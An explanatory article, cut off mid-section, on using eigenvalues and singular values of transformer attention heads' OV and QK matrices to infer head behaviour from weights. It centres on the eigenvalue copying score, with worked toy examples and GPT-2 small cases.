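# Eigenvalue and singular-value analysis of attention heads' OV and QK matrices

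## What are the OV and QK matrices, and what do eigenvalues and singular values measure?

Eigenvalue and singular-value analysis of attention heads is a group of methods for inferring what part of a language model does from its weights, the numbers set by training, without running the model on any text. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. An attention head is the part of a transformer (the network design behind most large language models) that carries information from one position in a text to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head by two matrices. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it carries from them. Standard linear algebra applies to both matrices,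 and researchers hope that a few eigenvalues or singular values can summarise what tens of thousands of weights do.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has been the main one studied in this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its embedding matrix W_E has one column of 768 numbers for each token. For each token in the text, the model looks up the column and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that the model keeps for each position and updates as it runs. Each of the model's 12 layers consists of 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP computes an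 output from the residual stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the vector at any point is the sum of the token's embedding, the position vector, and the outputs of all earlier components. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, starts from this sum to study which components can affect which. Researchers say that a head "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by one matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds the product of another.

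A head's computation goes as follows. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. The head multiplies x_j by its value matrix W_V, which gives a vector of only 64 numbers. For each position i it then takes a weighted average of these short vectors over position i and all earlier positions, with attention weights A_ij that sum to one. Finally it multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O, which brings the result back to 768 numbers. The averaging mixes positions and leaves the coordinates alone, while the two matrices do the reverse, so the order of the steps does not matter and the matrices can be multiplied together in advance:

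output at position i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The attention weights come from two further matrices, W_Q for the "query" at the position doing the looking and W_K for the "key" at the position it might look at. The score between the two is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head size, which is 8 for GPT-2 small:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / 8, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

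A softmax over all the available positions j turns the scores into the weights A_ij.

| Matrix | Shape in GPT-2 small | Highest possible rank | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 | 64 | map the residual stream into the head |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | 64 | maps the head's result back into the stream |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768 | 64 | maps an attended vector to what the head writes |
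| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | 768 × 768 | 64 | scores a pair of positions |
| W_U W_OV W_E | about 50,000 × 50,000 | 64 | maps an attended token to changes in all logits |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix, but it is the product of two smaller matrices, the first of which reduces the input to 64 numbers. Its rank is therefore at most 64, and it maps a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. A head can move only a small part of what the residual stream holds, and much of the analysis consists of identifying that part.

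Studying the products rather than the four separate matrices removes arbitrary choices in the individual factors. For example, replacing W_V with R W_V and W_O with W_O R⁻¹, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, changes the factors but leaves their product and the head's behavior the same.

### Reading a head as a table of tokens

W_OV still acts on residual-stream coordinates, which have no meaning individually because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a matrix that maps input tokens to output logits.

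Suppose that the head sits in a model with a single layer and no MLPs, and set positions aside. Then x_j is simply W_E t_j, where t_j is a column with a 1 in the row of the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. The head writes W_OV W_E t_j, weighted by attention, and the unembedding multiplies that by W_U. What the head contributes to the logits at position i is therefore

Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

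The matrix in brackets is the full OV circuit. The entry in the column for "France" and the row for "Paris" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "Paris" at any position that gives all its attention to "France". If the position gives "France" only half its attention, the head adds half that amount. The diagonal entries matter for copying because they measure how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit.

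The same substitution in the attention score gives the full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. Its entry in the row for "of" and the column for "France" is the score (before the division by 8) that a position holding "of" assigns to a position holding "France". These entries need more care than those of the OV circuit because the softmax works within one row, and adding the same number to every entry of a row doesn't change the attention. A larger entry in the row for "of" than in the row for "the" therefore does not imply more attention. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the rows against each other.

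The separation into two circuits is a real property of heads, and it limits what they can do. How strongly a head attends to a source token depends on both that token and the destination token, but what it writes depends only on the source token. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of the wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

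In deeper models, the full OV circuit describes only part of what a head does, because the stream at position j also contains what earlier heads and MLPs have added, and later layers process what the head writes. In an attention-only model, one can freeze the attention weights and multiply out the sums to get one term for each path from input to output. The full OV circuit is the term for the path that passes through this head and no other. MLPs are nonlinear, so they prevent a complete expansion, though this path still exists.

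The full table is too large to read entry by entry. With 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries per head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. But each head's table has rank at most 64, so a compact summary should be possible.

### Layer normalisation

The account so far leaves out an operation that real transformers apply each time a layer reads the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts from a vector the mean of its own entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. With the gains written as γ, the offsets as β, and **1** for the column of ones, this is

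LN(x) = (1/σ(x)) diag(γ) (I − **1** **1**ᵀ/768) x + β

Most of it is a fixed linear map. Subtracting the mean only deletes one direction, and the gains are constants after training. One can therefore "fold" these steps into whichever matrix comes next. In place of W_V the analyst uses

W̃_V = W_V diag(γ) (I − **1** **1**ᵀ/768)

and moves the constant W_V β into the bias, the fixed vector that the layer adds in any case. W_Q, W_K and W_U take the same treatment. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two further steps that have become standard. The first removes from each writing matrix the component that the next normalisation would delete anyway. The second centres W_U, because adding one constant to all the logits does not alter the probabilities.

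This preprocessing doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the matrices and potentially the numbers computed from them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that the composition score, a normalised size of the product of two heads' matrices, shifts substantially under such preprocessing. A published score for a head is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the weights was used.

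The factor 1/σ(x) cannot be folded into the weights because it depends on the input. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses the heads of the image model CLIP through their singular vectors, omits the factor because it does not change a vector's direction. That is correct, but the factor does change the vector's magnitude. It is a single positive number at each position, so it cannot change which tokens a head promotes most when it attends to "France", or turn promotion into suppression. It can change how strong the effect of attending to "France" is relative to that of attending to "Paris", since the two positions have different values of σ. Comparisons between heads in different layers have the same problem, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For heads in the first layer, normalising every column of W_E beforehand and using the result as the embedding avoids the problem.

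### The effective embedding

In GPT-2 small, the input to a head in layer 10 is not very close to the token embeddings in W_E, because the model re-encodes the tokens early in the network. It has to do this because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so W_U is W_E transposed. On the direct path from input to output, W_U W_E therefore has large diagonal entries, and without re-encoding the model would tend to predict that each token repeats. The first MLP layer seems to do much of the re-encoding.

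McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested whether later layers rely on the original embedding, W_E, by subtracting it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The model's predictions got very slightly better, with average loss on 3,000 documents falling from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore replaced W_E with the effective embedding, which is the first MLP layer's output for each token without information from neighbouring tokens. Although this layer is nonlinear, it gives one fixed vector per token, so the vectors still form a matrix and the full OV circuit becomes W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E).

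The effective embedding is a better approximation, but it is still imperfect. McDougall and colleagues studied head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) on the text where it helped the model most. When they kept only the part of its key input that lay along the effective embedding of the attended token, attention to that token fell by a median of 0.09, which is large relative to the original average of 0.21. A more elaborate substitute, which runs each token through all the earlier layers while blocking attention to the rest of the text, reduced the median drop to 0.06. L10H7 therefore responds in fair part to context, which no fixed vector per token can represent.

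Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), so folding is simpler. In grouped-query attention, several heads share key and value matrices. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, the 14 query heads in each layer share two sets of these matrices, so the OV matrices in each group of seven heads use the same W_V and differ only in W_O. The model also encodes position by rotating queries and keys. This puts a different rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K for every distance between tokens, so its heads do not each have a single QK matrix, as heads in GPT-2 small do.

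### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Mv points in the same direction as v if λ is positive, points in the opposite direction if λ is negative, and is zero if λ is zero. A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns every nonzero real vector off its original line.

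Singular values drop the requirement that the output resemble the input. Among all input vectors of length 1, find the one whose output is longest. Call this input v₁, the length of its output σ₁ and the direction of its output u₁. Then repeat the search among inputs at right angles to v₁, and so on until nothing is left. The lengths σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values, and each comes with a pair of singular vectors, an input direction v_k and an output direction u_k. Together they rebuild the matrix:

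M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The number of nonzero terms is the rank, so for W_OV in GPT-2 small the sum has at most 64. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each term to a neuron without the nonlinearity, because it detects one direction and writes another, with σ as the strength. Keeping only the k largest terms gives the best rank-k approximation to M, which justifies looking at the top singular vectors first.

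A model with only two tokens shows how far the two notions can come apart. Let its full OV circuit be

| | attending to "France" | attending to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "France" | 0 | 1 |
| change in logit of "Paris" | 4 | 0 |

The singular values are 4 and 1. The first pair of singular vectors reads "France" and writes "Paris", and the second reads "Paris" and writes "France". This describes the head completely and naturally. The eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The head doubles a mixture of one part "France" and two parts "Paris". If the sign of "Paris" is flipped, the head doubles the mixture and reverses its sign. These facts are less useful than the sum of the eigenvalues, which is zero. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and here those entries are both zero because neither token promotes itself.

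If the 1 becomes a 0, the head still turns "France" into "Paris" with strength 4, and the largest singular value is still 4, but both eigenvalues are zero. An analyst with only the eigenvalues could not distinguish this head from one that does nothing.

Two heads can also have the same singular values but different eigenvalues. A head that adds 3 to the logit of whichever token it attends to has the same singular values as a head that subtracts 3, because singular values measure lengths, which are never negative. The eigenvalues are 3 for the first head and −3 for the second. To find the sign from the singular value decomposition, one has to compare each output direction with its input direction.

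Eigenvalues help show whether a head returns what it reads, and the eigenvalue copying score summarizes them in one number. Singular vectors help show which inputs a head maps to which outputs. Researchers usually interpret these vectors by vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens that a direction promotes. Eigenvalues also require inputs and outputs to be in the same space. W_OV meets this condition, as does the full OV circuit once each input token is matched to its own logit. W_QK, however, takes two vectors and returns a score. Wang strictly assigns eigenvalues to OV matrices and singular values to QK matrices, but not everyone has followed this division.

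Eigenvalues also allow a computational shortcut that singular values do not. For any two matrices A and B of suitable shapes, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues but generally different singular values. The full OV circuit is the product of W_U W_O and W_V W_E, so its nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly applied this shortcut in their code to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Their later correction showed more interaction between heads in a two-layer model than the original diagram had.

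### What a reading of the weights can and cannot cover

The usual alternative to analyzing the weights is to run the model on many texts and watch what each head does. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) lists the drawbacks of this approach. A head may behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. Covering everything could mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible when the corpus is not public. Even then, the examples that most strongly activate a head can suggest the wrong explanation. The weights are the same for every input, and analyzing them takes little compute. Wang scored about 630 million possible connections between the components of GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

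Such a calculation describes what a head would do under given conditions, which Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic". The OV matrix determines what happens when the head attends to a name, but not whether it attends to one. That depends partly on the QK matrix, and also on position and on which other tokens compete in the softmax.

The OV and QK matrices also leave out biases. For OV this is mostly harmless, because attention weights sum to one, so the value and output biases add the same vector whatever the head attends to. For QK, McDougall and colleagues found that including the biases barely changed their results for L10H7, though this is evidence about only one head.

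Omitting later layers seems more serious. The full OV circuit treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. McDougall and colleagues found that most of L10H7's effect on the loss does take this direct route, as one might expect with only one layer above it. A head in layer 2 has nine layers above it, and its output may be used mainly by those layers and lie in directions that correspond to no token. Elhelo and Geva suggest this is likely why their method, which interprets heads through the vocabulary, identifies fewer functions in early layers.

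## How do the eigenvalues of an OV matrix measure copying?

A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries in the full OV circuits of their one-layer models and found that most heads seemed to use much of their capacity for copying. They wanted a way to detect copying automatically, and eigenvalues were a natural candidate.

### What a positive eigenvalue means

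The full OV circuit is the matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E. It maps a vector of attention weights, with one entry per token, to a vector of logit changes, also with one entry per token. If v is an eigenvector of M with a positive real eigenvalue λ, then attending to a mixture of tokens weighted by v raises the logits of those tokens in the same proportions.

Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, very roughly, as a set of tokens that raise one another's probability. The set could be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as different capitalisations of one word. Eigenvectors generally have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposed sets, for example singular and plural words. A head cannot pay negative attention to a token, but one can read the negative entries as a comparison. Moving attention from singular to plural words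 raises the plural logits and lowers the singular ones.

A toy head shows this in numbers. Let the vocabulary be "he", "she" and "the", and let the head size be 2, so that the head can extract only two numbers from a token. The first number is 1 for "he", −1 for "she" and 0 for "the". The second is 1 for "the" and 0 for the other two. For each unit of the first number the head adds 2 to the logit of "he" and subtracts 1 from that of "she". For each unit of the second it adds 1 to "she" and subtracts 1 from "the". Its full OV circuit is

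| | attending to "he" | attending to "she" | attending to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "he" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| change in logit of "she" | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| change in logit of "the" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

One eigenvector has weight 2 on "he", −1 on "she" and 0 on "the". Applying the table to it gives 6, −3 and 0, so the eigenvalue is 3, and the head copies the distinction between "he" and "she". A second eigenvector has weights 2, 3 and −4. Applying the table reverses every sign, so the eigenvalue is −1. Its largest weight, by magnitude, is on "the", which this head suppresses. The third eigenvalue is 0, because the outputs from equal weights on "he" and "she" cancel out.

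This notion of copying is wider than a token raising its own logit, which can be useful. In models slightly larger than those in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. This helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Other heads are borderline cases because of how text is split into tokens. GPT-style tokenisers usually store a name with the space in front of it, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". A person would call that copying, although the input and output tokens differ. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it was hard to choose a single right definition, and they adopted the eigenvalues as a working one.

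### The score

A head of size 64 has up to 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalue copying score reduces them to one number:

copying score = Σ_k λ_k / Σ_k |λ_k|

For the toy head, the score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 1 only if all nonzero eigenvalues are real and positive, and −1 only if they are all real and negative.

Complex eigenvalues need a little care. Since M is real, they come in pairs a + bi and a − bi. The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, to which the pair contributes 2a. Each member has absolute value √(a² + b²), so the pair adds 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator. If θ_k is the angle between λ_k and the positive real axis in the complex plane, then the real part of λ_k is |λ_k| cos θ_k, and the score becomes

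copying score = Σ_k |λ_k| cos θ_k / Σ_k |λ_k|

The score is therefore an average of cosines weighted by the eigenvalues' magnitudes. A positive eigenvalue has cosine 1 and a negative one −1. A pair at right angles to the real axis has cosine 0, so it pulls the score towards zero. For example, a head that turns "one" into "two", "two" into "three" and "three" back into "one", all with strength 1, has eigenvalues 1 and a pair at ±120 degrees. The cosines are 1, −½ and −½, so the score is zero, which seems right for a head that never returns the token it reads.

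Multiplying all of a head's output weights by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged. This is convenient because the input-dependent factor in layer normalisation doesn't affect the score, but it also means that a head with a score of 0.95 may hardly affect the logits. The score is undefined when every eigenvalue is zero, as with a head that only turns "France" into "Paris".

A head at the negative end of the scale writes the reverse of what it reads. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports such heads in a small transformer that processes sequences of vectors instead of words. The OV circuits of all the second-layer heads look like the negative of an identity matrix, and the paper uses the eigenvalue score to classify them as negative copying heads. In language models, Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads with large negative eigenvalues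 in W_OV attend mainly to the current token. They speculate that these heads delete information from the residual stream, which would free space for later layers.

### What random weights would give

A high score would mean little if random weights often produced one. As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues used Ginibre matrices, which are square matrices with entries drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. The eigenvalues of a real Ginibre matrix are distributed symmetrically about zero, so positive and negative ones are equally likely. Many are complex, but some lie exactly on the real line, and the complex ones tend not to lie close to it. The comparison is inexact because an OV circuit is a product of several matrices, but the OV circuits in Elhage and colleagues' models appeared to have the same eigenvalue pattern at random initialisation.

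The baseline score is therefore about zero, and a rough calculation gives its spread. For a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius about 8 fairly evenly. Their average absolute value is two-thirds of the radius, so the denominator of the score is about 340. The numerator, as explained below, equals the sum of the 64 diagonal entries, which has a standard deviation of 8. The standard deviation of the score is therefore only about 0.02.

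The spread depends on the number of eigenvalues. The documentation of TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, uses a random 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2 as an example. Its two nonzero eigenvalues are −6.29 and 2.31, which would give a score of −0.46 by chance. Real heads have many more eigenvalues, though a few may dominate. Trained embeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so a random head attached to them would probably score further from zero than 0.02 suggests.

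Trained heads look quite different from this baseline. In a one-layer, attention-only model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged from the eigenvalues that 10 heads were significantly copying, and they reached the same view by reading the expanded weights by eye. They based "significantly" on the distribution of scores, not a statistical test, but the baseline is so close to zero that the exact cut-off probably matters little for the strongest heads.

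### The link to the diagonal

The numerator of the score also has a more concrete meaning, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, known as the trace:

Σ_k λ_k = tr(M) = Σ_t M_tt

The toy head's diagonal entries (2, 1 and −1) and its eigenvalues (3, −1 and 0) both add up to 2. Dividing the trace by the vocabulary size gives the average effect of a token on its own logit. The copying score therefore has the same sign as this average, and Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average".

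The average gives every token the same weight. GPT-2's vocabulary includes tokens such as " RandomRedditor", which almost never occur in ordinary text but count as much as " the". A head could raise the logits of all the common words it attends to and still have a negative trace if it lowered the logits of enough rare tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can lower some tokens' own logits, as the next section explains in detail.

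They also checked the diagonal directly and found that its entries tended strongly to be positive, in agreement with the eigenvalues. This is reassuring about how large the effect is and how many tokens share in it. It is a less independent check on the direction of the effect, because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues must have the same sum, by the identity above.

Centring W_U beforehand also changes the diagonal, so it can change the copying score. A head that adds 1 to every logit, whatever it attends to, has no influence on the model's predictions. But every diagonal entry of its circuit is 1, its only nonzero eigenvalue is positive, and its copying score is 1, the maximum. Centring W_U turns this circuit into a matrix of zeros. Most real heads will be much less extreme, but a component of this kind can still inflate their scores.

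### Computing it

With 50,000 tokens, M would take up about 10 gigabytes for a single head, and finding the eigenvalues of a matrix that size is slow. The calculation never needs M itself. Split the circuit at its narrowest point:

A = W_U W_O, with 50,000 rows and 64 columns
B = W_V W_E, with 64 rows and 50,000 columns

Then M = AB, while the product in the other order, BA, is only 64 × 64. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of AB with a nonzero eigenvalue, so that ABv = λv. Multiplying both sides by B gives

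BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)

Bv cannot be zero, because then ABv would be zero. Bv is therefore an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue λ. The same argument works in the other direction, so AB and BA share all their nonzero eigenvalues, and zero eigenvalues do not affect the score.

In practice the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply W_E by W_U to get a 768 × 768 matrix. All the heads in the model can use the same one.
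2. For each head, multiply by W_V on the left and W_O on the right, which gives W_V W_E W_U W_O.
3. Find the 64 eigenvalues of this matrix.
4. Divide their sum by the sum of their absolute values.

For the toy head, the columns of A are what the head writes, (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the rows of B are what it reads, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Applying the reads to the writes gives

| BA | first write | second write |
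|---|---|---|
| first read | 3 | −1 |
| second read | 0 | −1 |

The entry below the diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 3 and −1. These match the nonzero eigenvalues of the 3 × 3 table.

The time needed to find a matrix's eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of its width, so reducing the width from 50,000 to 64 cuts the computation in step 3 by a factor of several hundred million. TransformerLens stores such products in factored form and computes the score for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds.

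### A shortcut that fails for the Frobenius norm

Moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and the trace, but it can change the Frobenius norm. Elhage and colleagues' code also used this step when computing the Frobenius norm.

The head that turns "France" into "Paris" with strength 4 shows why. Here A is a single column with a 4 in the row for "Paris", and B is a single row with a 1 in the column for "France". AB has one nonzero entry, 4, so its Frobenius norm is 4. B picks out the "France" entry of A, which is 0, so BA is the single number 0 and the invalid shortcut would give this head a norm of 0.

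The error affected a diagram of how heads in a two-layer model use one another's outputs. The diagram included K-composition, in which a later head computes its keys from what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues measured it by

‖W_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. Written out, the matrix in the numerator is W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V. The code took the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O instead.

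By chance, these rearranged products measure a real interaction, because they are large when the later head builds its queries from the same subspace that the earlier head moved information into. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, do this with the output of a head that attends to the previous token. The faulty diagram therefore showed the induction mechanism very clearly but filtered out most other interaction, which made it seem that the second-layer heads drew on only one first-layer head.

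Elhage and colleagues published the corrected diagram beside the original in a comment on the paper. The link between induction heads and the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. No other diagram was wrong, and the copying scores are unaffected because the rearrangement is valid for them. There is also a fast method for the norm that does work:

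‖AB‖_F² = tr(AᵀA BBᵀ)

Both AᵀA and BBᵀ are 64 × 64, so this costs little more than the faulty version.

### Two versions of the score for GPT-2 small

One can also take the eigenvalues of W_OV alone, without the embedding and unembedding, so the matrix in step 2 becomes W_V W_O. TransformerLens computes both versions for every head in GPT-2 small. The two versions correlate highly but not perfectly, and the documentation does not explain several outlying heads. L11H11, in the last layer, scores highly on the W_OV version.

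The two scores can differ because the full-circuit 64 × 64 matrix has a factor W_E W_U between W_V and W_O, which is the only difference between it and the W_OV version. If that factor were a multiple of the identity matrix, the scores would be equal. In GPT-2 small, W_U starts out as the transpose of W_E, so W_E W_U gives more weight to directions along which the token embeddings vary more. The full-circuit version therefore mostly measures copying of whatever distinguishes tokens in the embedding, while the W_OV version counts all directions of the residual stream equally. A head that copies positional information, or something an earlier head wrote, might score high on W_OV but unremarkably on the full circuit.

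Neither version in TransformerLens uses the effective embedding, although it is closer to what late heads receive as input. Either version could use it by replacing B with W_V MLP₀(W_E), and the product BA would still be 64 × 64. The library does fold layer normalisation into the weights by default.

### Statistics with similar names

Several papers describe the score in words that fit a different statistic. The score's originators, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), define it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* as the ratio above, but then explain it as measuring what fraction of the eigenvalues are positive as opposed to negative. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a study of a one-layer model with two heads, gives the same formula but labels the result the fraction of positive eigenvalues. One of its values,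 for a QK circuit, is −0.65, which cannot be a fraction of eigenvalues because it is negative.

The differences are easiest to see with a few invented spectra:

| Nonzero eigenvalues | Copying score | Share that are real and positive | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −1, −1, −1 | 0.54 | 25% | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, −10 | −0.54 | 75% | −7 |
| 3 + 0.3i, 3 − 0.3i | 0.995 | 0% | 6 |
| 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 0.02 |

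Counting positive eigenvalues ignores their size, so one large eigenvalue of the opposite sign can make the count and the score disagree. A strict count of real eigenvalues also misses a complex pair that is nearly real, even though the matrix leaves the corresponding directions almost unchanged. The trace always has the same sign as the score, but it grows with the head's weights, so a large trace can come from large weights or from consistent copying.

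*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting when a model contradicts or ignores its retrieved documents, needs to identify copying heads. Its appendix describes the method of Elhage and colleagues as finding the proportion of positive eigenvalues, and rejects it because it requires too much computation for models with large hidden sizes. The 64 × 64 calculation avoids most of that computation. Even for Llama-2-7B, one of the models in *ReDeEP*, the matrix for each head is only 128 × 128.

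*ReDeEP*'s replacement combines the trace with Gershgorin's circle theorem. The theorem says that each eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of discs in the complex plane, one for each row of the matrix. Each disc is centred on its row's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. *ReDeEP* flags outliers among the edges of these discs and ranks heads higher when they have few outliers and a large absolute trace.

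This has two problems as a measure of copying. First, in a table with tens of thousands of columns, each disc's radius is a sum of tens of thousands of terms and is usually much larger than the diagonal entry, so the discs reveal little about the signs of the eigenvalues. Second, taking the absolute value of the trace discards its sign, so a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to ranks as high as one that strongly copies them. ReDeEP's ranking may still pick out heads that are useful for detecting hallucinations, but its "copying head score" is a different quantity from the eigenvalue copying score.

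Other papers use "copying score" for measurements that do not involve eigenvalues. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), it is a token-recovery score computed from 5,000 random tokens and the top five outputs. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), it is a head's direct contribution, through its OV circuit, to the logit of the correct token in a repeated random sequence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) measures the causal effect of heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These measurements may well be related, but a threshold for one cannot be applied to another.

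### Does the score agree with what heads do?

Olsson and colleagues provide the main check of the eigenvalue measure against behaviour. They ran models on sequences of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and recorded each head's output. They multiplied this output by the unembedding to get the head's direct effect on the logits, subtracted the mean, and used a rectifier to set negative values to zero so that only increases counted. They then divided the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all the tokens in the sample, rescaled this ratio to run from −1 to 1, and averaged it over 10 sequences.

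Olsson and colleagues report that this test correlates well with the eigenvalue copying score in small attention-only models. They show this in a scatter plot but give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how often a head with a high copying score fails the test.

The two scales have the same endpoints, but −1 means something different on each. An eigenvalue score of −1 describes a head that reverses what it reads. Because of the rectifier, a behavioural score of −1 only requires that the head raise other tokens and not the attended one. A suppressing head and a head that turns each token into a different one could therefore both have a behavioural score of −1, while their eigenvalue scores might be −1 and 0, respectively. This makes the plot better evidence about heads that copy than about heads that suppress. Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that they forgot to put a start-of-sequence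 token before the random tokens in the test. As a result, some heads that detect repeated patterns in real text scored anomalously low.

The behavioural test is only partly independent of the eigenvalue score. In a one-layer attention-only model, a head's contribution to the logits is a weighted sum of columns of its full OV circuit, with the attention weights as coefficients, so the test and the score summarise the same matrix in two ways. Their agreement supports using the eigenvalues to summarise copying. That choice needed support because a matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the full OV circuit is the right matrix to examine, because in these models that is nearly guaranteed. In deeper attention-only models, earlier heads also contribute to what a head reads, so the test is somewhat more demanding.

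The check would be most useful in a model with MLPs, where the table may be a poor description of what the head receives. Olsson and colleagues studied models with MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters, but they considered eigenvalue analysis much more complicated in large models with MLPs and identified induction heads by behaviour instead. A search for later work found no comparison of the eigenvalue copying score with behaviour across the heads of a larger model with MLPs, though one may exist.

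In a related test, McDougall and colleagues examined the diagonal of the full OV circuit for L10H7 in GPT-2 small, using the effective embedding. The weights suggested that this head suppresses whatever it attends to. In 78% of the cases on web text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the 10 that the head's direct effect suppressed most. So the OV table can predict behaviour in a model with MLPs, at least for one head with a very consistent diagonal and only one layer above it.

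In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three very small character-level language models with MLPs, each with four layers of six heads. Kundu then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of those layers, without the embedding or unembedding, to see whether it would rediscover this kind of circuit analysis unprompted. In all 15 runs, the heads Claude named as copying heads included the one that Kundu had measured as copying. This suggests that W_OV and the other layer weights contain enough information to identify a copying head, even when the model has MLPs and the embedding and unembedding are missing. However, Claude was free to choose its own methods, so the result does not show how well the eigenvalue score would have done alone.

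## Can a matrix with only positive eigenvalues fail to copy?

A matrix with only positive eigenvalues can fail to copy, as Elhage and colleagues noted when they introduced the measure. They thought positive eigenvalues were necessary for copying but not sufficient. A head whose eigenvalues are all positive may still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to, so they claimed only that such a head is "copying on average". They explained that this can happen because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. The score can also change when the model's predictions don't, and it doesn't reflect how small the eigenvalues are compared with everything else the head does. Matrices small enough to check by hand show all three problems.

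### Eigenvectors that are not at right angles

Take a model with three tokens and a head of size 2 with this full OV circuit:

| | attending to "France" | attending to "the" | attending to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "France" | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| change in logit of "the" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| change in logit of "Paris" | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 0, so the copying score is 5/5 = 1. Attending to "the" or "Paris" raises that token's own logit, but attending to "France" lowers the logit of "France" and raises that of "Paris".

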